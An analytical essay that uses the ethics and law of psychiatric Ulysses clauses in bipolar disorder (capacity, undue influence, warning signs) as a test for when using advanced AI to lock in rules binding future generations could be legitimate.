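# Psychiatric Ulysses Clauses as a Test of Legitimate AI Lock-In

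## What a Ulysses clause is, and why it is compared with AI lock-in

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person states, while well, how they want doctors to treat them in a future mental health crisis. Some directives contain a Ulysses clause, which requests treatment or hospital admission even if the person later refuses it. Psychiatrists and lawyers also call this a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract. The name comes from Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses tells his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and still sail past them. Ethicists and lawyers have argued about such clauses since the early 1980s, and those who accept them usually attach conditions. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same image, because advanced AI might let people alive today set rules that later generations could not undo.

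*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a man who wants a Ulysses clause but has no legal way to make one. P is a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder, whose manic episodes last a few months each. He has been in hospital about twenty times. When he is well, he stays close to his two adult children, pursues his interest in music and understands his illness clearly. When he is manic, he thinks he is well and that everyone else has the diagnosis wrong. In one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed.

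P complains that doctors step in only after he has deteriorated badly. "They'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse," he says. His family recognise the early signs and often report them to his clinical team, but at that stage he resists treatment and seems to be in control of the risks, so he usually falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment. For three years P has therefore repeatedly asked to be detained and treated under England's Mental Health Act as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control". He asks for this even though he knows from experience what compulsory treatment is like and hates it. He has listed the signs to watch for, including fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talk about philosophical questions.

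### How the clause differs from an ordinary directive

P wants to authorise force against himself, and to have it start earlier than the law would otherwise allow. Gergel and Owen find that none of the three older legal tools for making decisions about care in advance fits his case. An advance refusal can bind doctors in England once the patient has lost the ability to decide, but it can only rule treatments out, and mental health law can override it. An advance statement of wishes lets a patient request particular treatments, but doctors need not comply. A patient can also appoint a proxy, such as a relative, to decide on their behalf, but where treatment involves force, mental health law takes over and gives the proxy no formal role.

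This runs against the usual purpose of advance planning in psychiatry, which is to reduce coercion. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* that randomised trials of advance planning documents have mainly tested whether the documents help people avoid admission, whereas a person who writes a Ulysses clause requests it. The moral argument for honouring that request rests on precedent autonomy, the idea that the preferences a person held while able to decide take priority over the ones they express after losing that ability.

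Much therefore depends on capacity, the ability to make a particular decision, which requires understanding the relevant information, applying it to oneself, weighing it and expressing a choice. Mania tends to impair the ability to apply the information to oneself. A manic patient may argue fluently about the risks of mania in general and still not see that they are running those risks now. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, and they report that patients often regain it in about a month. This is strong evidence about people already ill enough to be admitted, but P's request concerns the days or weeks before, when his capacity is slipping and an assessor might reasonably judge that he has it or that he lacks it.

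Gergel and Owen also distinguish this kind of capacity from legal capacity in human rights law, which is a person's standing to hold rights on an equal basis with others. A patient who cannot currently decide about medication keeps that standing in full.

### Capacity-sensitive and capacity-insensitive clauses

A capacity-sensitive clause overrides a person's refusal only if they have lost capacity, while a capacity-insensitive clause overrides it even if they still have capacity.

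Gergel and Owen's own proposal is capacity-sensitive. Under it, P would draft the directive with a clinician during a well period, drawing on his past episodes, and would list his warning signs and perhaps how many of them must appear. When those signs appeared, his team would first offer him the treatment he had approved. If he refused, they would assess his capacity at once, and the assessors would have to take his list into account as evidence. They could detain and treat him only if they found he had lost capacity, and a tribunal or court would oversee the treatment. If they found he still had capacity, his refusal would stand, and he could revoke the directive.

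Gergel and Owen give a Dutch example of a capacity-insensitive clause, taken from work by Berghmans and van der Zanden. A woman with bipolar disorder had a directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents and neglecting her own care. Nobody had to check whether she could still decide for herself. On its face, the directive would have applied if she had only invited people to dinner and bought presents. Gergel and Owen object that the signs overlap with things that healthy people do.

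Some writers nevertheless think a Ulysses clause should apply regardless of capacity. Gallagher, whom Gergel and Owen quote, defines it as a clause that the signer cannot revoke even while "technically competent". P's case gives this reading some support. He asks for admission even if he still seems to have some control, and a capacity-sensitive clause fails him whenever an assessor finds that the control is real. Gergel and Owen answer that assessors who know P's history will recognise the loss of capacity sooner than assessors who meet him once and see only a talkative man. That probably makes such failures less common, but it can't eliminate them, because doctors who must respect every refusal made with capacity will sometimes have to respect one that the signer wanted them to ignore.

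### Where the conditions come from

The early debate took place mostly in law and ethics journals. Rebecca Dresser published a legal analysis of the "voluntary commitment contract" in 1981, and in 1982 Winston and colleagues asked in the *Hastings Center Report* whether a person can consent to a Ulysses contract. One recurring objection drew on John Stuart Mill, who held that a contract to become a slave is void because the signer gives up the liberty that makes contracts binding. If a patient who signs a Ulysses clause also gives up that liberty, the signature cannot justify the clause.

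Dutch writers and legislators tried to define the conditions under which a patient's advance agreement could be valid. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, an article in the journal *Tijdschrift voor Psychiatrie*, sets out ten basic requirements for an agreement in which a person with a recurring illness sets the terms of a later admission. The agreement is meant to hold even if the person then refuses admission and does not meet the legal test of dangerousness. The article treats self-binding as a form of treatment planning in which the patient, not the doctor, decides how to balance welfare and autonomy.

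Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. According to Gergel and Owen, patients' organisations pushed for the change because liberal reforms in 1994 had tied compulsory treatment to immediate risk, and they wanted it to be available earlier for people who chose it. Few people have used the provision. The many complicated safeguards made the directives hard to write and slow to apply, and Gergel and Owen blame this for the low uptake. The Netherlands replaced the underlying statute in 2020 and kept a place for self-binding in the new one.

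Stephenson and colleagues searched the English-language literature for every peer-reviewed article that gave ethical reasons for or against Ulysses clauses in psychiatry, and found 50. Of these, 38 mention the argument that the clauses promote the patient's autonomy and 26 mention the argument that they threaten it, so at least 14 mention both. The reviewers coded every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author endorsed it, so these counts show what people in the field argue about. They are a much poorer guide to who is right, particularly as only seven of the articles included any empirical evidence.

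Stephenson and colleagues suggest that Ulysses clauses are the leading example of both respecting and violating autonomy because the two sides mean different things by the word. Overriding P's manic refusal serves autonomy if autonomy means living by one's considered, long-term plans, but reduces it if autonomy means being able to do what one wants at the moment. They add that several of the most serious objections, including Mill's slavery argument, seem to apply only to capacity-insensitive clauses, since a capacity-sensitive clause takes no decision away from anyone who had the capacity to make it.

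The review also reports a survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed the clauses, and 411 of the endorsers gave distorted thinking during illness as their reason. Only 38 respondents believed that they kept their capacity when unwell, and 26 of them did not endorse the clauses. That group is small, but the results indicate that people accept a Ulysses clause because they accept a cognitive asymmetry, the claim that the binder judges clearly now and the bound party will judge badly later.

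From all this Stephenson and colleagues draw a set of safeguards, and they recommend that pilot projects test them:

- Clinicians tell the person about the alternatives and the risks, including the risk that doctors will override wishes the person expresses in a crisis.
- Someone assesses the person's capacity when they write the directive and again when doctors want to apply it.
- A third party helps with the drafting, using a template with prompts for the conditions for involuntary treatment and its maximum duration.
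- An independent body reviews the use of the directive, quickly enough that the review does not defeat the purpose.

### AI lock-in

AI lock-in means using advanced AI to make a rule, value or institution very hard or impossible for later people to change. The people who set such a rule are its founders, and those who later live under it but took no part in making it are its successors.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the fullest case that this is possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argues in three steps. First, the founders of an institution could preserve a detailed record of their values by storing AI minds that understand those values and can apply them to new cases. Error correction and copies in many places would protect the record from decay. Second,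 the founders could staff the institution with AI systems that pursue the stored values, and guard against drift by checking those systems against freshly reset copies or by taking majority votes among many of them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no rival on Earth could dislodge it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are more confident in the shorter figure, since a civilisation could stay stable that long simply by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens. They consider the middle step of their argument the weakest, because nobody can yet show that AI systems would keep their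 values over such periods. They stress that they are arguing about what is feasible, not predicting that anyone will do it.

Rulers have often wanted their order to last, but they aged and died, their heirs saw things differently, and soldiers and officials could refuse to carry on. An institution that runs on loyal AI would be new because it would not depend on any of these people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, describes a related use of AI as "commitment technology". For example, two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty, and could set it up to last indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

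Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in once an earlier uncertainty about it has largely gone. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. The three prefer their own definition because Ord's requires specifying which people or machines have the option of changing what. They acknowledge that theirs does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Much of the moral question depends on this distinction. The conditions on Ulysses clauses are one attempt to draw a similar distinction for individuals, between a binding that a person has good reason to accept and one that merely traps them. Neither Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman nor the psychiatric writers apply these conditions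 to AI, so doing so is an extrapolation.

### Who has asked for a Ulysses pact for AI

The most direct call for an AI Ulysses clause is Lukas Egger's *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Egger compares AI to the Sirens' song because it offers great rewards but risks extinction. He asks for systems that would let humanity choose its limits "while we still can", but names no mechanism. He recognizes that people could undo the limits they set for themselves, and closes with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box.

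The economist Dani Rodrik has also used the image, in his essay "Five Stages of AI Grief". Sinha (2026), in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, reports that Rodrik urges people to restrain themselves as Ulysses did, and objects that this leaves out the sailors who tied the knots. In Homer, Ulysses begs for release and two of his men add more rope, so they do the resisting for him. Sinha therefore asks for external rules and a human in the loop. Sinha's example of a rule is professional licences that require a minimum of work without AI, just as pilots must log their own landings.

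Anthropic has already had trouble with the metaphor. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections it thinks its models need as they become more capable. When the company released a third version in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had understood the earlier policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", with a promise to pause development unilaterally under some conditions. Anthropic had always kept the power to revise the policy, which makes it rather like Frog's box. Karnofsky defends the looser approach by arguing that AI changes fast and a firm commitment can tie a company to measures that no longer help safety. Readers may discount this somewhat, because he works for the company that the commitment would have bound. But his worry about binding oneself to the wrong thing applies more strongly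 to a commitment that nobody can revise.

Egger, Rodrik and Anthropic's critics all have in mind people who bind themselves or their contemporaries. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2022), in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*, comes closer to the problem of binding successors. Perez groups AI safety with climate change and asteroid impacts as problems that successive generations must work on, but that each generation is tempted to leave to the next. He calls for a credible contract between generations that would commit current and future governments. Unlike P, who is reliable when well and can then bind the unreliable self, the people drafting Perez's contract would already feel the temptation.

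### What the conditions can and cannot establish

The psychiatric argument does not show that meeting the conditions for a Ulysses clause is enough to make a lock-in legitimate. Those conditions regulate a case in which a person signs for themselves. A group of founders could show that they understood what they were doing, foresaw a specific danger, named the triggers, gave the decision to an independent body and set an end date, but they would still be binding other people.

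Using them as necessary conditions is more promising, though they may be necessary only when a lock-in is defended by comparison with a Ulysses clause. A founder who says that successors' objections should not count, because successors will be in no state to judge, is relying on the justification that makes a Ulysses clause acceptable. That justification requires the founder to say what the period of bad judgement is and how anyone would tell that it had begun. If the founder can't do both, the comparison fails, but the rule might still be defensible on other grounds. People defend constitutions, treaties and basic rights without claiming that anyone's judgement is impaired, and the lock-in would have to be defended in the same way.

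The left-hand column below lists conditions from the psychiatric literature. The questions restate them for founders, which neither Gergel and Owen nor Stephenson and colleagues propose.

| Condition on a Ulysses clause | Question for founders |
|---|---|
| The signer has capacity and chooses freely | Do the founders understand what they are fixing, and is anyone pressing them to fix it now? |
| The signer foresees a particular episode | What period of bad judgement do the founders expect, and what experience is the forecast based on? |
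| The signer names observable triggers | Which signs would bring the rule into play, and could ordinary disagreement set them off? |
| Doctors override only a person who has lost capacity | How could anyone show that successors who object are unable to decide for themselves? |
| Someone independent assesses the case | Who would judge, if the founders also chose or built the judge? |
| The power expires, and a capable signer can revoke it | When does the rule lapse, and how can capable successors end it sooner? |

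## Capacity and free choice when the binding decision is made

A Ulysses clause has authority over a patient in crisis only because she was well and choosing freely when she signed it. If she was already ill that day, or her husband had pressured her into signing, the document gives doctors no added justification for holding her to it. Defenders of the clauses therefore want someone to examine the circumstances of the signing. Gergel and Owen would let a person sign only if they can currently judge their future healthcare needs, are choosing freely and with adequate information, and are requesting treatment that a suitable clinician recommends based on earlier episodes.

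### What the assessor looks for

An example helps distinguish the four parts of capacity. Suppose a woman wants a clause that has doctors admit her for up to six weeks when certain signs appear. To understand the clause, she must be able to explain that staff may keep her in hospital and medicate her while she protests, and that she can change or cancel the document as long as she has capacity. To apply it to herself, an ability lawyers call appreciation, she must accept that she has the illness and that she will be the one protesting. According to Gergel and Owen, mania tends to impair appreciation, whereas patients on general medical wards who lack capacity usually have cognitive problems. An assessor who checks only whether she can follow an argument may therefore miss a failure of appreciation.

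To weigh the decision, the patient must compare the damage of an untreated episode with what compulsory treatment is like, and compare the clause with milder options such as an ordinary directive. She must then express a choice and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

Whether a person has capacity and chooses freely does not depend on whether the choice is a good one. In a 2020 ruling on assisted suicide, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a free decision requires a will uninfluenced by acute mental disorder, knowledge of the alternatives, no undue influence from others, and a wish that lasts. The court did not allow anyone to judge the person's motives by religious teaching, social norms or "objective rationality". *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025)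 discusses this ruling alongside the rules on advance directives.

Assessors still have to decide how much ability is enough. Dutch guidance for long-term care, Richtlijnenlangdurigezorg.nl's *Handreiking Beslisvaardigheid en wilsbekwaamheid* (2024), advises professionals to presume capacity, to judge it for the decision at hand, and to require greater ability as the consequences become more serious. A stricter standard seems right for a document that authorises force, but it also gives an assessor who dislikes someone's choice a way to justify requiring more.

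The signer of a Ulysses clause may be better informed than most patients. Gergel and Owen point out that she has already been through both the illness and the treatment, which few people have done when they consent to an operation. The American clinical psychologist Kay Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, wrote such an agreement after surviving a suicide attempt. It asks for hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy if she reaches that state again, even if she is unwilling. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven Dutch patients who had such directives, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said she had learned more every time she got ill, until she could list the drugs she would accept and the ones she would not.

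### The Dutch check at drafting

In the Netherlands, the signer must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the professional responsible for their care. A physician who is not treating them must then find that they have capacity. GGZ Oost Brabant (2024), a Dutch mental health provider, tells patients in a leaflet that to have capacity they must understand what the directive means and be able to foresee its consequences.

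Dutch law requires no such assessment when someone writes an ordinary advance directive, even one that refuses life-saving treatment. Gloeckler and colleagues argue that unequal treatment of this kind needs a strong justification. The usual justification, that psychiatric patients are fragile even when well, is weak. Gergel and Owen reject it, noting that people with bipolar disorder can fully recover their capacity between episodes. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) report that the patients, relatives and professionals they interviewed in Germany worried less about capacity at signing than about judging it later, in a crisis.

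A better reason for the check, which none of these writers gives, is that a patient in crisis may well insist she was not herself when she signed. Her doctors can answer her if an outsider examined her at the time and recorded the result. A person who refuses resuscitation in advance can rarely raise the same objection when the refusal takes effect.

The capacity test can't detect pressure. A woman can understand the clause, apply it to herself, weigh it and choose it, and still sign because her partner has said he will leave if she doesn't.

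### Pressure from relatives and clinicians

Undue influence occurs when someone with power over the signer obtains the signature for their own purposes. For example, a relative may want a quieter house, or a clinician may want a patient who takes the tablets. The patient also knows that the clinician can start the process of compulsory treatment anyway. Gergel and Owen cite the argument that all cooperation between psychiatric staff and patients takes place in a "coercion context", because both sides know that force can be used if they disagree.

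A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals each had a duty to watch the other's influence on what she wrote. A professional in Potthoff and colleagues' study described families in which worry about the illness gets mixed up with arguments about how to live. In such a family, a relative can say during a dispute that it is time to apply the directive.

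Ethicists have raised several fundamental objections to Ulysses clauses, for instance that the person in crisis is no longer the person who signed. Patients, relatives and professionals in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK mostly do not hold these objections, but they do share the worry about undue influence. Two earlier Dutch studies, with 35 and 66 interviewees, reported it as a key challenge. It is less prominent in van Melle and colleagues' interviews with people who had real experience of the directives, which is mildly reassuring. But the patients were invited through their professionals, so a patient whose psychiatrist had pressured her to sign was unlikely to be among the seven interviewed.

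The remedies all add another person to the discussion, though people disagree about who it should be. One suggestion is a person of trust, usually a relative or friend. Another is a neutral facilitator, such as a peer expert (someone who has been a patient and now works for the institution). Some of van Melle and colleagues' interviewees said that peer experts can mediate between patient and professional and make sure the patient's view is heard. Patients in the German study wanted to choose which professional took part.

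Gergel and Owen doubt that relatives or non-clinical advocates should have a formal role. Relatives may be the source of the pressure, they may lack clinical knowledge, and no professional body oversees them. A manic patient may also turn against the relative who holds the power. Gergel and Owen would rather strengthen the patient's relationship with the clinician, and they accept that some risk of abuse will remain. The psychologist's idea of mutual checking seems more robust, because a partner and a clinician usually want different things. It offers little protection when they want the same thing, such as an early admission that suits them both.

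### Putting founders through the same test

The extrapolation to founders works better for some parts of the test than for others.

How well founders can understand what they are imposing on others depends heavily on the rule. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is fairly easy to grasp and would probably mean much the same in a century, unlike an instruction to promote human flourishing as some founding text defines it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists developments between 1925 and 2025, including the atomic bomb, oral contraceptives, digital computers, decolonisation and the spread of secular human rights, and argues that AI could soon compress a century of such change into a decade. Delegates who permanently fixed the meaning of flourishing at a conference in 1925 would have understood their own words but very little of their effect. Founders also lack the patient's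 main source of knowledge, which is experience, because nobody has yet lived under a permanent rule that AI enforces.

The appreciation requirement carries over poorly from patients to founders. A patient has to see that the clause will be applied to her, while founders have to see what their rule will mean for people unlike themselves. A founder can speak movingly about future generations while picturing his own grandchildren, much as a manic patient can discuss mania sensibly without recognising it in himself. Including delegates from many countries and religions would help, because they would at least disagree about what people want, but none of them would come from the future generations the rule will affect.

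Weighing the options is more feasible, because a founding body can hear evidence and compare a permanent rule with a renewable one, or with waiting. If the Dutch guidance is right that decisions with serious consequences require more of the decider, the standard here should be about as high as possible.

Expressing a single choice is easy for most patients but hard for an assembly. Suppose three equal blocs face three options. The first bloc prefers a permanent rule, then a renewable one, then none. The second prefers a renewable rule, then none, then a permanent one. The third, made up of countries whose companies dislike regulation but dislike uncertainty more, prefers no rule, then a permanent one, then a renewable one. Two blocs prefer permanent to renewable, two prefer renewable to none, and two prefer none to permanent, so each option loses to one of the others. The order of the votes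 therefore decides the result. A chair who wants the permanent rule can get it by holding the vote between renewable and none first, then putting the winner against permanent.

### Rivalry as a form of undue influence

Rivalry differs from pressure by a pushy relative, because the relative wants the patient to sign, while a competing country or company may not care whether the founders sign anything. Rivalry often affects founders only by making them afraid, and fear alone does not invalidate consent. P asks for a clause because he dreads his next episode, and nobody thinks this makes his request invalid. Rivalry undermines consent when it stops founders from weighing what they are doing, or when it gives someone with an interest in the outcome power over them.

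There is some evidence that competitive pressure interferes with people's ability to weigh risks. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected general attitudes to risk to affect their choices. They found neither effect. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

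If the players had been weighing the stakes, they should have reacted when the ceiling rose by half, but they reacted to each other instead. The researchers looked for that pattern after their main predictions had failed, so the result needs to be replicated. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play in only one of the two fullest statistical models, and only after rounds in which both players had been safe. Volunteers in a game are also in a very different position from a cabinet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. That is a prediction, and the paper gives no examples of officials who have reasoned that way.

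The commercial version gives particular people leverage. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes leading AI companies as private firms with an incentive to beat competitors, whatever their mission statements promise. It quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) adds that many of these firms are losing money very fast, so their managers probably fear for the firm's survival as well as its market share. One of the 272 experts who rated risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation and lead the big AI providers to create their own standards.

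Founders would need AI companies to explain the technology to them, just as a patient needs a clinician to explain treatment, and in both cases the person explaining has something to gain. A patient can usually find a physician who isn't treating her, but founders would have more trouble finding experts with no stake in the AI race, particularly if the companies competing in it own the best models.

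*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all counter the pressure that competition puts on people to be careless. Nearly all this evidence is also about building AI quickly, whereas founders would be adopting a rule. A race could just as easily stop countries from agreeing to any rule. Rivalry would lead to lock-in if a government that expects to fall behind rushes to accept any rule that preserves its current position, or if the leader wants to make its lead permanent. Both seem plausible, but nobody has yet observed either.

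### An assembly with ninety days

Suppose delegates from sixty countries have ninety days to agree on a rule for AI. The two countries with the strongest AI have said they will act independently after that. Each fears that the other will let AI systems own companies and gain an economic lead by doing so. On the last evening, the delegates adopt a single article that bars AI systems from ever holding property or legal rights. AI inspectors in every large data centre will enforce it, and the delegates have instructed them to ignore any later amendment.

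The delegates meet only the easier part of the understanding test. The article is short, and they know what the inspectors will do, but they don't know whether some future AI systems will have experiences that matter morally, and much of the rule's effect depends on that. They fail the appreciation test because they are thinking of the software of their own day, not of future people who may have lived alongside AI for generations and want to treat it differently.

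The delegates also fail on weighing, though more time could have fixed this. They spent one afternoon on a proposal for a ten-year renewable ban, and much of the remaining time watching the two leading countries. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The assembly had more than 24 hours, but its decision was permanent. It did express one choice, provided that the order of the votes did not determine the result. It is doubtful that the choice was free, since the two countries that threatened to leave also supplied most of the technical advisers.

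The German court's requirement that a wish be lasting suggests a solution. The assembly could adopt the ban for a year and then vote again with different advisers. The deadline is a reason to have some rule in place by day ninety, and a temporary rule would be enough.

The delegates might answer that they can get agreement only now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds everything up. By the time a one-year ban lapsed, one country might be strong enough to refuse to renew it. This objection is serious and might justify a term much longer than a year. To justify a permanent ban, the delegates would have to show that every shorter term would fail, which is hard to do in ninety days.

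### Constitutions written under pressure

A defender of the assembly could also point out that ordinary constitutions would fail this test, including those of the United States and Japan, which hardly anyone thinks are void. Delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 soon after an armed revolt in Massachusetts. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned the large states that if the small ones did not get their way, they might find a foreign ally. American occupation staff drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946, and the Japanese government accepted it under pressure.

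The reply is right that pressure at the founding does not make a constitution void, but much of the reason is what happened afterwards. Americans have amended theirs 27 times, and the Japanese have kept theirs in force since 1947 with a legal procedure for changing it. When people can change a rule and choose to keep it, their choice can make up for a bad beginning. The assembly's successors could never make that choice. They would obey the article because the inspectors left them no alternative, so their obedience would not show whether they accepted it.

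The terms that founders extracted under pressure and then made hard to change have also aged worst. Small states, for example, won equal votes in the Senate, and the Constitution forbids taking a state's equal vote away without its consent. Many Americans now think this is unfair but have almost no way to change it.

Germany is a harder case for this argument. West German politicians wrote the Basic Law of 1949 under Allied supervision and put human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment, and most Germans seem glad of it. So a permanent clause adopted under pressure can turn out well. Yet Article 146 of the Basic Law allows the German people to replace the whole document by a free decision, whereas the assembly's inspectors would have orders to prevent any such replacement.

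## Foreseen episodes and defined triggers

For a Ulysses clause to be acceptable, the signer must be well and under no pressure when she signs. She must also foresee the particular episode of impaired judgement the clause is meant for, and name triggers, the observable signs that put the clause into effect. People with bipolar disorder are well placed to do this because many have already been through the same kind of episode several times.

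### What a patient learns from earlier episodes

P drew his list of signs from the episodes behind his twenty or so admissions. Some, such as fast speech, would appear in any textbook account of mania, but others, such as "bible-bashing" and going travelling, are personal to him. A doctor meeting him for the first time could not know that a sudden plan to travel is a bad sign for him.

Research on relapse suggests that many patients could write a similar list. Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues (2020), in *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 22 studies of prodromes, the early symptoms that come before a full episode. Before a relapse into mania, patients often noticed talkativeness, racing thoughts, more energy or overspending. These were among the most frequently cited signs only for mania and its milder form, hypomania,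 not for depression. In one study, more than 70% of patients also named signs of their own, such as "getting very angry with my ex-wife". In another, patients and relatives mentioned reddened eyes, loud music and, as with P, increased religiosity.

The warning period is short but usable. In five of the studies, the average time between the first signs and the manic or hypomanic episode ranged from 7 to 30 days, and a sixth found a median of 17 days for mania.

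First episodes are much harder to foresee. *Prodrome or risk syndrome* explains that early symptoms count as a prodrome only if the illness follows, so nobody can fully describe one until the illness has begun. The signs people remember from before their first episode also have low specificity, meaning they are common in people who never become ill. In one study covered by Andrade-González and colleagues, adults with bipolar disorder recalled that before the age of 16 they were easily bored and worried too much. A clause that used these signs as triggers would apply to most teenagers.

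Experience also makes people overconfident about their warning signs. *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse* reports interviews with 23 patients, all of whom could name at least one early sign that had preceded a recent relapse. But they were interviewed after the relapse, and bad weeks that don't end in relapse are easy to forget. Warning signs are less reliable for predicting a relapse in advance. *Models to predict relapse in psychosis* describes a study that combined several warning symptoms into a score. At its best cut-off, the score caught 39% of relapses and wrongly flagged 24% of the cases in which no relapse followed.

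Some relapses also come with almost no warning. According to *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia*, only about half of 145 patients with schizophrenia said at least a week passed between the first noticeable symptoms and the relapse, and 7 to 8% said less than a day passed. Mania usually builds up more gradually, so P's list may work better than these figures suggest, but it still shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

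### Two ways to use a list of signs

Under the Dutch directive, two of the eight listed signs were enough on their own to authorise six weeks of compulsory care. Gergel and Owen report that the signs included dinner invitations, presents and a "basic rejecting attitude". A woman who objected to being taken to hospital could easily seem to have such an attitude, and her refusal would then count as one of the two signs needed to override it.

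Listing more signs adds to the risk. Suppose a healthy woman has a 10% chance of showing each of the eight signs in any given fortnight, and that the signs occur independently. Her chance of showing at least two in the same fortnight is about 19%, and she would more likely than not qualify for admission within two months. If the directive required three signs, the fortnightly chance would fall to about 4%, but her doctors would have to wait longer in a real episode. Real signs are also not independent, since dinner invitations and presents, for example, tend to coincide in December.

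In Gergel and Owen's proposed model, the signs only start an assessment. P's team would offer him the treatment he had approved in advance, and assess his capacity if he refused it or behaved in a way that prevented it. With an ordinary advance directive, doctors assess capacity first and turn to the document only if the patient lacks capacity. Gergel and Owen reverse the order so that the document helps the assessors judge capacity. This matters most in early mania, when a patient's views can be fully coherent on the day and only his history gives the assessors grounds for doubt.

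Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe what they believe is the first published case of someone using such a clause. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote that when she is becoming manic she spends a lot of money, sleeps badly, has too much energy and invites "random people" into her life. For these signs, her document recommended a quick response and higher doses of medicines she could tolerate. It reserved hospital admission for when she was "psychotically manic". A separate part described how she thinks, speaks and behaves once she can no longer make decisions about her care. When she relapsed, she agreed with the document at first, but as her symptoms got worse she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed.

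This was partly true, because the team had postponed the drafting when her mood dropped. But the document also contained a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time she wrote it and a note in her own words that her thinking had cleared. Her clinicians could therefore check her objection against a record instead of treating it as another symptom.

The assessment takes time, and it may find that the patient still has capacity. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern about using the clauses early is how to be sure that a person's capacity is impaired so soon after the first signs. The Dutch example avoids the delay by not assessing capacity. But when the signs are misleading, a healthy woman can lose six weeks, whereas under Gergel and Owen's model she would have to sit through an unnecessary assessment. That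 seems a good reason to prefer their model, even for patients who will sometimes get help later than they wanted.

### Episodes that founders could name

Founders who want to bind their successors are mostly in the position of someone who has never been ill. They may have good reasons to fear a future period of bad judgement, but nobody has lived through one in a world with advanced AI. The psychiatric literature contains no description of such episodes in whole societies, but four seem plausible enough to examine.

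After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Congress apologised in 1988 and blamed racial prejudice, "wartime hysteria" and a failure of political leadership. A country can therefore recognise a period of panic afterwards, much as P recognises his manic episodes, but it is harder to find a sign that would have identified the panic at the time. Haste, an obvious candidate, is unreliable because a rule that blocked hurried laws would have stopped both the Patriot Act and the Emergency Banking Act. Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, within three days of its introduction. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933, and historians generally credit that law with helping to end a run on the banks.

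A race to drop safeguards has a much shorter record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a related danger, in which one developer pauses, others go ahead, and those with the weakest protections set the pace, but it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others come under pressure to match it. At least some signs of this would be public, because companies publish their safety policies and anyone can compare versions. For example, Anthropic's policy once listed destructive cyberattacks as a risk whose threshold it had yet to settle, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. An observer could count such deletions across the industry, but could not tell from the count whether a company was cutting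 corners or had learned that a rule was useless.

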